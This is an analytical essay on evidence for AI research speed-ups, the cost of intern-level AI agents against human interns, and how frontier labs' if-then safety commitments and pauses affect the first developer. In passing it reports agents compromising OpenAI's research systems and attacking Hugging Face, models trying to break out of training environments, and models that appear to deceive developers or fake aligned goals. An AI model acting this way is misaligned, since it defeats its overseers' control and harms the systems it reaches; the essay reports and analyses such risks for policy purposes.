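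Most companies are not building AI, so their experience shows what intern-level help does without a feedback loop. The evidence on individual programmers is hard to interpret. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later version, returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

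METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out of the trial. Developers who are certain that AI will finish a task quickly don't want to risk being told to do it by hand. These dropouts make researchers increasingly dependent on self-reports, which the first trial showed to be unreliable.

People report smaller gains from AI when asked about value instead of speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The gap between speed and value makes sense if people use AI heavily for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A programmer who makes a chart of test results in five minutes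 instead of two hours has worked 24 times as fast, but has added little value if nobody needed the chart.

Faster coding may not lead to a proportional increase in released software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other work behind a release took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean that coding had been a little over a third of the work. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it with users and getting approval. An AI intern might help with some of that, but it is best at coding.

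The downloads suggest that demand is another limit, which the speed-up formula leaves out. People have only so much time for new apps, and a company that releases twice as many may divide the same customers among them. An AI company's research is different because the company can use every improvement in its next model. That is one reason to expect a larger speed-up inside AI companies than elsewhere, and not to apply METR's figure to the rest of the economy.

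### Young workers

If AI can do interns' work, junior workers might be affected first. At Anthropic, juniors' share of technical hires has fallen from 27 per cent to 9 per cent. The company may be replacing juniors with Claude, but their share could also fall without it hiring fewer of them. A company that made 100 technical hires in one period and 300 in the next would hire 27 juniors both times if their share fell from 27 per cent to 9. A young company preparing to sell stock may also need more experienced managers and engineers for reasons unrelated to AI.

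Data on the wider labour market are consistent with this. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. If AI did beginners' tasks and left experienced people to direct it, we would expect a gap confined to the youngest workers.

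The dispute is over how much of this gap AI caused. Software and customer service jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but companies also hired heavily for them during the pandemic and then cut back when borrowing became expensive. Companies that stop growing usually stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, so a slump unrelated to AI could produce a similar gap. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing companies in the same industry that adopted AI at different times. If AI is the cause, the gap should open when a company adopts it and grow as the models improve.

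Neither result would show that AI has reached the intern milestone, because employers can stop hiring before AI can do the work. Cutting junior jobs could also further limit AI's benefits. If choosing and reviewing work is the bottleneck, companies will need more people who are good at it, and most of those people learnt it by starting as juniors.

### From faster research to a transformed economy

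The formula applies to a whole economy much as it does to a project. Suppose 30 per cent of all spending goes on work that AI can do, and AI makes that work ten times cheaper. What used to cost 100 now costs 73, so people can afford about 1.37 times as much. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 1.6 per cent of growth a year, which would be an enormous gain for a rich country, but the extra growth would then stop. Even free AI could not raise the gain above 1.43 times, because most of what people buy would still need builders, nurses and land. As the work AI does got cheaper, it would also make up a smaller share of spending, so further improvements would matter less.

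CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes one group of observers as seeing the use of AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Compilers and search engines also took over much of what programmers used to do, without causing an explosion in software progress. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that competition between companies, rather than technical capacity, was probably the biggest force behind AI progress in 2025. On that view, cheap AI researchers would help, but the pace would still depend heavily on how much companies were willing to spend.

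The opposing view is that these limits hold only while f stays fixed, and that automated research would raise it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe a chain in which AI models develop more capable models, perhaps setting off an "intelligence explosion". Companies then deploy these models throughout the economy, speeding up production and the invention of other technologies. If those technologies include robots that can build houses and care for patients, the 70 per cent of spending that AI couldn't affect begins to shrink, and the ceiling of 1.43 rises with each task that robots learn. Once machines can do every task, including making more machines, the formula sets no ceiling.

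This is a good answer to the claim that today's bottlenecks are permanent, but it doesn't show how long they will last. Some research speeds up with more thinking, but some has to wait for physical processes. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however many agents analyse the data. A robot factory needs land, permits and machine tools from other factories. AI might shorten these steps by designing better trials or smaller factories, and advocates of rapid growth expect it to find many such shortcuts. Opponents expect each shortcut to reveal another slow step. CSET's workshop did not resolve the disagreement, but its report calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

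Some people moved sharply towards the faster view after METR's report. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt, who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, said the report made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely, and that Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance of AI companies building it within the next year. The findings support a change of mind about research inside one AI company, but they are much weaker evidence of acceleration elsewhere, since nobody has yet measured a comparable effect in drug development, robotics or construction.

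An intern-level AI is near the start of the chain. People still decide what to try and judge the results, and under the formula, those tasks limit how much research can speed up. The AI could still help remove that limit by speeding up the development of a system that can do those tasks. Forecasters would learn more from a fall in how much direction agents need than from a rise in their output, because needing less direction would show f rising towards 1. If agents produced more but people directed them as closely as before, research would only get closer to the same limit.

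## Working out what the first system costs to build and run

An AI may be able to do an intern's work long before it can do it for an intern's pay, and the intern milestone requires both the ability and the low cost. Leaving out the cost condition could put the milestone months or years earlier, when employers would still find interns cheaper. There is also the cost of building the system, which is highest for the first company to do it.

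### The cost of an accepted task

Employers need finished work, so they should compare what accepted tasks cost and not what attempts cost:

cost of an accepted task = (cost of one attempt + cost of reviewing it) / success rate

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per accepted task, including the cost of failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each accepted task, and an engineer has to review both.

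The imaginary agent that took the intern test cost $1,216 per accepted task, 29 per cent less than the $1,714 for an intern. Each of the agent's attempts cost $900. Suppose $300 of that paid for computing and $600 paid for five hours of an engineer's time, at $120 an hour, to answer the agent's questions and review its code. An intern's attempt cost $1,200, made up of $960 for two days' work at $60 an hour, including overheads, and $240 for two hours of supervision.

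The next table changes the agent's figures and leaves the intern's alone.

| Change | Computing | Help and review | Success rate | Cost of an accepted task | Cheaper than the intern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $600 | 74% | $1,216 | Yes |
| Lower success rate | $300 | $600 | 50% | $1,800 | No |
| Nine hours of help and review | $300 | $1,080 | 74% | $1,865 | No |
| Expensive computing | $2,000 | $600 | 74% | $3,514 | No |
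| Free computing | $0 | $600 | 74% | $811 | Yes |
| Free computing, much lower success rate | $0 | $600 | 30% | $2,000 | No |

If nothing else changes, the agent loses its advantage when its success rate drops below about 53 per cent or when help and review take more than about eight hours. Cheaper computing can't make up for a very unreliable agent, because engineers still have to read everything it gets wrong.

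The formula assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, but some tasks are beyond an agent however often it tries. A sensible employer would then let the agent try once and give the failures to an intern, which costs $1,346 on average ($900 plus 26 per cent of $1,714). This changes the cost but not which option is cheaper, because trying the agent first saves money exactly when the formula gives a lower cost than the intern's. Like the GDPval calculation, in which checking used up most of GPT-5's saving, this one leaves out the damage from bad work that a reviewer accepts by mistake.

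### Why the newest results are expensive

An AI often uses a great deal of computing the first time it manages a difficult task. METR runs agents until their results stop improving, because it wants to find the best they can do at any price. A time horizon can therefore include work that costs more than anyone would pay.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. It divides the cost of attempting a task by the time the task takes a person. Each agent has a "sweet spot" where this hourly cost is lowest. At their sweet spots, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

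Costs rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of what an agent can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. These figures are per hour of work attempted, and agents fail about half the time on the longer tasks. The formula therefore doubles the last two figures to about $240 and $700 per hour of successful work, not counting review.

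Ord found that agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that continues, AI will first reach each horizon at an impractical price, and employers will have to wait for the price to come down. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR may have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the price of an older model, which could make the estimates several times too high.

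Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar pattern in the cost of running benchmarks. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and by a factor of almost 32 for the most capable models. But the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and on some benchmarks much of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 a task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people usually find easy.

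Epoch AI published a partial reply to Ord's wider argument about these costs. Its author agrees that when a model can already solve a task by using more computing, that is often cheaper than training it further. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra computing would otherwise have made possible. The training may also have become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Still, the author agrees with Ord that models do these harder tasks largely by working through more steps, each of which costs money.

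### How fast the price falls afterwards

Once an AI system achieves a result, the cost of repeating it falls very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's measurements of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached the score, slowing to 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

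Answering a multiple-choice question is very different from doing an intern's assignment. Companies may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which lowers the price of reaching a given score without lowering the price of real work as much. A reader of the article also argued that AI companies have been running at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline across the wider market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token for models of equal ability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Most of the decline came in steps when companies released new models, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Individual models' prices fell by only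 about 7 per cent a year, so a customer who never switched models saved little.

Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu estimates how price relates to ability across all the models on sale. An employer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will do better than Zhu's average.

The projected date of the milestone depends heavily on which estimate is used. If help and review cost $600 and the agent succeeds 74 per cent of the time, it matches the intern's cost once its computing costs about $670 an attempt.

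| Computing for one attempt when the agent first succeeds | Wait if the price falls 47% a quarter | Wait if the price falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5 months | 26 months |
| $20,000 | 16 months | More than 6 years |

### Tokens, tasks and reviewers

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because the agent may use more tokens. If the price drops from $10 to $5 per million tokens but the agent uses four million tokens instead of one million, the cost of the attempt rises from $10 to $20.

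Researchers don't yet know which effect is larger. In November 2026 Zhu withdrew an earlier result about the price of completed tasks because the data could not support it. The new estimates ranged from a fall of about 38 per cent a year to a rise of about 120 per cent, and all were compatible with no change. The data contained only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, taken in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that the number had never changed. The price of completed tasks may have stopped falling, but these data can't show it. Researchers also can't use them to test Epoch AI's much faster decline, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance.

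American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41 per cent from $1.15 in March, according to Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending (Fortune, 2026). But the share of use going to the most advanced models fell from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Some of the saving therefore came from choosing weaker models, which might need more attempts or more review to finish the same work, so the lower price per token doesn't show whether the work itself became cheaper.

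Another reader of Roodman and Bye expected the cost of finished work to fall by much less than 13-fold a year, because that cost also includes retries, checking software and the person who signs off the result. The example agent supports this. If its computing became 13 times cheaper, each attempt would use $23 of computing instead of $300, but would still need $600 of the engineer's time. The cost of an accepted task would fall 31 per cent, from $1,216 to $842. Making computing free would then save only another $31 per task, and the employer would gain far more from an agent that needed less checking.

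### What $600 a day doesn't show

In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. OpenAI's own costs could be lower if those prices include a profit, or higher if they don't cover all its expenses. Public prices are a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up if it could have sold the same computing to customers, but that may differ from the cost of running the system.

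OpenAI also pays the $600 on top of the researcher's salary. eWeek describes the agents as a layer of labour around each researcher. The relevant comparison is therefore between a researcher with agents and the same researcher without them, which gives little evidence of whether an agent could replace an intern.

The figure also doesn't account for how often the agents succeed. At $600 a day, a researcher spends $3,000 in a five-day week. Computing then costs $750 per accepted task if the agents finish four intern-sized tasks that week, and $3,000 if they finish only one. The lower cost leaves room for some review before an intern becomes cheaper.

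### What the first developer pays for

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated in May 2026 that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars. Only five companies had been able to spend that much, and three of them had little success, so a company can spend as much as a first developer and still not be first. Training costs for the most advanced language models have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, a company that spends $2 billion on one model would need about $7 billion for its successor a year later.

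Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but their total spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total includes computing to serve customers, so it is far more than Anthropic spent on training any one model.

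The cost of the final training run also leaves out the experiments that failed. Suppose a company tries ten ways of making agents reliable at long tasks, each costing $100 million, and one works. The company has spent $1 billion, but a competitor that learns which one worked can get the same result for $100 million. This gives a leading company a strong reason to keep its methods secret, as Anthropic did when it removed details from METR's report on its research.

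### How cheaply followers catch up

Followers need less computing than the leader did, even without learning its secrets, because better algorithms spread through the industry. Anthropic's safety policy uses an example in which algorithmic efficiency triples in a normal year. At that rate, a model that costs $3 billion to train would cost $1 billion to match a year later and about $330 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. These figures are illustrative. The saving could be larger if the follower trains its model on the leader's published outputs, or smaller if the leader's advantage depends on data only it has.

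Companies behind the leader have caught up quickly on tests. Epoch AI found in 2025 that leading performance became available on consumer hardware within a year. This is encouraging for companies that release open models, which anyone can download and run, but the evidence is older and mostly covers short questions. An agent doing an intern's work has to keep track of a large codebase for hours, so an open model could match the leading model's test scores well before it could do the work as well.

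The sooner competitors catch up, the less time the developer of the first intern-level agent has to earn anything above its running costs. Suppose that agent costs $3 billion to build. The example agent saves $498 on each accepted task compared with an intern, so even if the developer could keep the whole saving as profit, it would need about six million accepted tasks to recover its investment. An intern working steadily through two-day tasks attempts about 30 in a twelve-week summer, and reviewers accept about 21 of them, so six million accepted tasks is the work of about 286,000 interns. A follower that spent $1 billion would need only two million tasks and could charge less. The first developer would also earn money from the model's other uses, so interns' tasks wouldn't have to cover the whole $3 billion.

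### Does being first pay?

The usual reply is that the first developer can charge a high price while nobody else has anything as good. Roodman and Bye suggest this is one reason prices fall so fast at the beginning. If so, part of the early fall is lost profit rather than a lower cost of running the model. The fast fall also means that the advantage is brief. If the price drops 66 per cent a quarter, a product that sells for $100 in its first quarter sells for $34 in the second and about $12 in the third. The developer would have to sell almost three times as many units each quarter to keep its revenue steady. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* makes a similar point, that large profits are hard to imagine if a lead is only a "fleeting advantage".

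Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this overstates the threat from open models. The leading companies are also lowering the price of older abilities, so a customer who wants something cheaper doesn't have to leave them. For example, Zvi notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as close in quality to its flagship Astra at a much lower price. Cutting prices helps a developer keep its customers, but it doesn't restore the high price that was supposed to pay for training. Developers can do well with cheap models only if sales grow enough to make up for the lower margins.

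A better reason to be first is that the company can use the system in its own research, where the benefit doesn't depend on what customers will pay. Mink points out in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that leading companies get powerful models early, so they have time to work out how to use them, and that they can afford to run them on a large scale. Suppose a developer uses an intern-level agent privately for six months, and it makes research 1.7 times as fast, which is about what METR's estimates imply for AI's effect at Anthropic. The developer would make just over ten months of normal progress, adding about four months to its lead.

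But that calculation assumes that the other companies have no useful agents. If theirs already make research 1.4 times as fast, the developer gains less than two months. Its advantage would also shrink if the extra experiments needed computing that it could otherwise have sold. The benefit is therefore largest when the company's private system is much better than anything its competitors can build or buy, and when its research is limited by labour rather than computing.

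That is also the argument for keeping the system unreleased. Competitors can't train on its outputs, study how it behaves or use it to speed up their own research. But the company gives up revenue when it could charge the most, and has to find another way to pay for the training and for all the computing its staff use. Competitors may still learn that the milestone is achievable, which could persuade them to invest more.

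A company can avoid part of this trade-off by withholding its strongest model and selling a weaker one. OpenAI did this when it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before release and still offered Sol, although it did so because Astra had failed on safety, not to keep a research advantage. The weaker model brings in money, but competitors can learn from it. If it can already do an intern's work, competitors can buy most of the benefit. Otherwise, the company has to pay for its intern-level system without selling any of that system's work.

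## Attaching safety requirements to the milestone, and what the first developer pays

The first company to build an AI that can do a researcher's job may be the first to need expensive safeguards for it. The company's engineers have to keep thieves from copying the model, and its safety staff have to argue convincingly that using it won't end in disaster. The company may have to stop selling or training models until they finish. A rule tied to the milestone doesn't yet apply to a competitor four months behind, because it doesn't have such a model.

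### If-then commitments

Companies attach these duties through if-then commitments, which Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains. If a model has a specified capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay release or development until it does. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it. The developer would also have to make theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, highly unlikely. If it couldn't prevent theft to that standard, it shouldn't even store the model.

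People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect it to bring safeguards soon, while someone who expects such models much later will think it requires little more than some testing. The commitment also helps a company plan, because staff can work out which safeguards they need and by when. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show the capability is near.

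A job-equivalent milestone fits easily into the "if" part, but the "then" part is harder to write because an AI that can do a researcher's job endangers people less directly than one that can advise on weapons. AI might then improve faster than people can make it safe, a model with wide access to a company's systems might sabotage its successors, or a government might steal the model and put thousands of copies to work on its own research.

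### What follows when a model reaches a research level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take on its own at the automated-research threshold from those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own measures include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for threats. Anthropic also promises risk reports with at least one outside review.

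The industry list is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if its users are backed by a leading government or a malicious employee has full access. It should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic expects this to require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, describe that level as protection against theft by governments.

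OpenAI's April 2025 rules require strong security for models at the High level for self-improvement. At the Critical level, the company has to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes its current practice for all its leading models, whether or not they have reached a research level. A model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it for practical work, and another before release. It trains without live internet access, in closed environments that teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

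Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, left the company to choose safeguards case by case. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development or release, or find another way to keep models below the capability level. In September 2025 it extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models at its research capability levels. This matters because a company can get most of the benefit of an AI researcher without selling it.

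All three companies therefore plan for stronger security and a written argument. They differ mainly in whether anything has to stop. OpenAI's written rules require a halt at the Critical level, although the company can relax its requirements in some circumstances. Anthropic's own list doesn't include a halt.

### A four-month lead and three months of safeguards

In this invented example, Company A reaches a research level on 1 January, and Company B, which is improving at the same speed, will reach it on 1 May. The safeguards required at that level take three months and cost $150 million. Until they are ready, a company may not sell its model or train a better one. The first company to sell such a model makes an extra $200 million a month in profit until the other starts selling one too.

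| Who has to follow the rule | A starts selling | B starts selling | Months A sells alone | A's extra profit, less safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | 1 May | 4 | $800 million |
| Only A | 1 April | 1 May | 1 | $50 million |
| Both, three months each | 1 April | 1 August | 4 | $650 million |
| Both, but B copies A's safeguards in one month | 1 April | 1 June | 2 | $250 million |

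If the rule applies only to A, it costs the company $750 million, of which $150 million is for the safeguards and $600 million is from the delay. A's research lead also shrinks from four months to one, because B keeps training while A waits. If the safeguards took five months, B would start selling a month before A.

A rule that applies to both companies eventually restores A's lead. A is only one month ahead during April, and its lead grows back to four months while B waits from May to July. A therefore has to trust the authorities to treat B in May as strictly as they treated A in January. The final lead equals the original lead, minus A's delay, plus B's delay. If B can copy A's safeguards and finish in one month, A ends up two months ahead (4 − 3 + 1). Good safeguards should spread quickly, but the first developer has to do the work of inventing them, just as it has to run the failed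 experiments that followers can skip.

An earlier milestone would reduce A's delay. If A had an intern-level agent in October and started work on the safeguards then, it could finish by January. It would still pay the $150 million but wouldn't lose any time. This is a good reason for a lower threshold, such as the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic dropped, although a lower threshold only helps if engineers can build the safeguards before they have the model that needs them.

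Some safeguards also benefit the company that pays for them. If B stole A's unprotected model in February, A would lose its lead, so A has its own reasons to pay for security. Safeguards that mainly protect other people are the hardest to justify to shareholders.

### What OpenAI's restrictions did to its research

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of what restrictions do in practice, although concern about hacking prompted them, not the research intern milestone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber ability.

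On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. After the evidence about Astra emerged on 7 August, OpenAI moved that model into more secure research environments.

Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total before the restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Most of Astra's computing in the preceding weeks had gone to testing the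 new safety measures, so the 59.2 per cent doesn't measure lost progress.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the result as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. If the same thing happened at Company A, three months without its best model would set it back by less than three months, because researchers could test ideas on weaker models and use the results later. The rule would also slow research less than intended. A government that wanted to slow AI research as a whole would have to limit a company's total computing or how the company could use it. OpenAI similarly concludes that talks about the pace of AI should cover how companies use computing that new controls have freed up.

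Safeguards also add to running costs. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, though The Rundown AI notes that this varies a lot between kinds of work. For the imaginary intern-level agent, 20 per cent would raise the cost of computing for each attempt from $300 to $360 and the cost of an accepted task from $1,216 to $1,297. That is still well below the intern's $1,714, so this monitoring is affordable, and a first developer would lose far more from a delay than from paying for it.

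OpenAI's delays varied a lot. Its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, which meant it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was released two days later, less than four weeks after the first evidence of this capability. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was still unreleased in mid-November. In both cases OpenAI decided when the safeguards were good enough.

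### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Under Anthropic's original policy, its safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped this promise in February 2026.

Its main argument was the one in the example. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would provide the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models kept reaching a "zone of ambiguity" where tests could not show whether they had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests,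 and longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end. Politicians had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

The last reason was that one company may be unable to put some safeguards in place alone. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that security at level 5, meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Assuming three months for safeguards is optimistic if a company can't finish them alone.

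Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what others did. In 2024 Karnofsky recommended that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a noncompliant developer was close to building more capable models. He expected companies interested in such commitments to build most of the next generation's best models, so the clause probably wouldn't matter soon. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's version changed. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

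OpenAI's 2025 rules have a similar clause. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI confirms that the danger has changed, announces the adjustment, and keeps its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

An escape clause protects the first developer by weakening the rule when competition is closest. In the example, B is on track to reach the level from the day A stops, so A could claim the exemption almost immediately. Anthropic's new policy uses different conditions but has a similar effect. The company promises to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a model at the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The delay lasts only while the company believes it has a "significant lead". If A counted anything under two months as insignificant,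 it would stop for two months and then resume a month before its safeguards were complete. If it expected B to catch up "soon", it might not stop at all.

If every competitor near the threshold has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them and to delay until it can. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy's list of scenarios omits the most likely one, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. He also objects that the policy has no check that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong. He thinks the planned safeguards deal mostly with theft and misuse, and hardly at all with the danger that AI research speeds up out of control.

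Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a far more credible warning than a report. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new risk reports. If Anthropic believes the problem is collective, they say, it should push harder for regulation.

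Anthropic has since complicated its own argument by accepting delays that its policy doesn't clearly require. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is close to what happens to Company A when the rule applies only to it, although a company that holds back a release can still use the model for research.

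On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to safety-related projects. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a four-month lead to two and a half months.

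Tech Trenches replies that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It accepts that the company probably did move something, because Anthropic's October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives Anthropic partial credit, writing that it sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. A voluntary delay shows that one company can slow down for a while, but not that it would do so again when the lead is smaller.

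### How consequences can bend definitions

Williams and Freund say Anthropic had another reason for the change. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold triggers very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. In the example, finding that its model has not reached the threshold is worth up to $750 million to Company A when the rule applies to no other company.

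When a milestone brings prestige instead of duties, a company is tempted to say it has been reached. OpenAI had made its research intern a public goal, and it announced success under a definition that includes tasks of a few days, although it had published success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours. It didn't link the announcement to the research levels in its safety rules. Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold did bring duties, and Anthropic also settled a doubtful point in its own favour, by counting an employee who never directly answered its survey question as a no.

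These are only two cases, from different companies with different milestones, and there are counterexamples. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cyber level despite the consequences. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 while still unsure whether its models needed them. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, but by then meeting it no longer committed the company to pause. Claude had also improved a great deal since February, so we can't tell how much dropping that commitment influenced the declaration.

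Companies also revise thresholds as they approach them. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that can survive and copy itself on its own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards. The company said it had set the original requirement before it understood the threat well, and no longer believed these abilities called for stricter safeguards.

In July 2026 Anthropic ruled that its automated-research threshold doesn't cover AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met, because it would expect the trend to continue and not accelerate. This is a reasonable decision for a rule about runaway progress, though a company trying to avoid the duties attached to the threshold would make the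 same kind of decision.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. In 2020 people might have agreed to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or to fake having the right goals, and models have since done these things or come close. The proposal would stop companies from redefining danger as they get used to it. But everyone would have to agree on what the earlier commitments would have been, and Anthropic's downgraded threshold suggests that some of them would have been wrong.

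Splitting the requirement into smaller steps might work better. If a single threshold triggers a three-month delay, one doubtful verdict decides whether A loses $750 million. If three thresholds each triggered a one-month delay, each verdict would decide about $250 million, and A would have less to gain from interpreting any one threshold narrowly. An outside body could also decide whether a company has reached the level, and apply the same definition when the company wants to advertise that it has.

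### Duties in law

Unlike a company's promise, a law can apply to every developer. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models require similar documents, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's risk reports resemble the reports that the Californian and European rules require.

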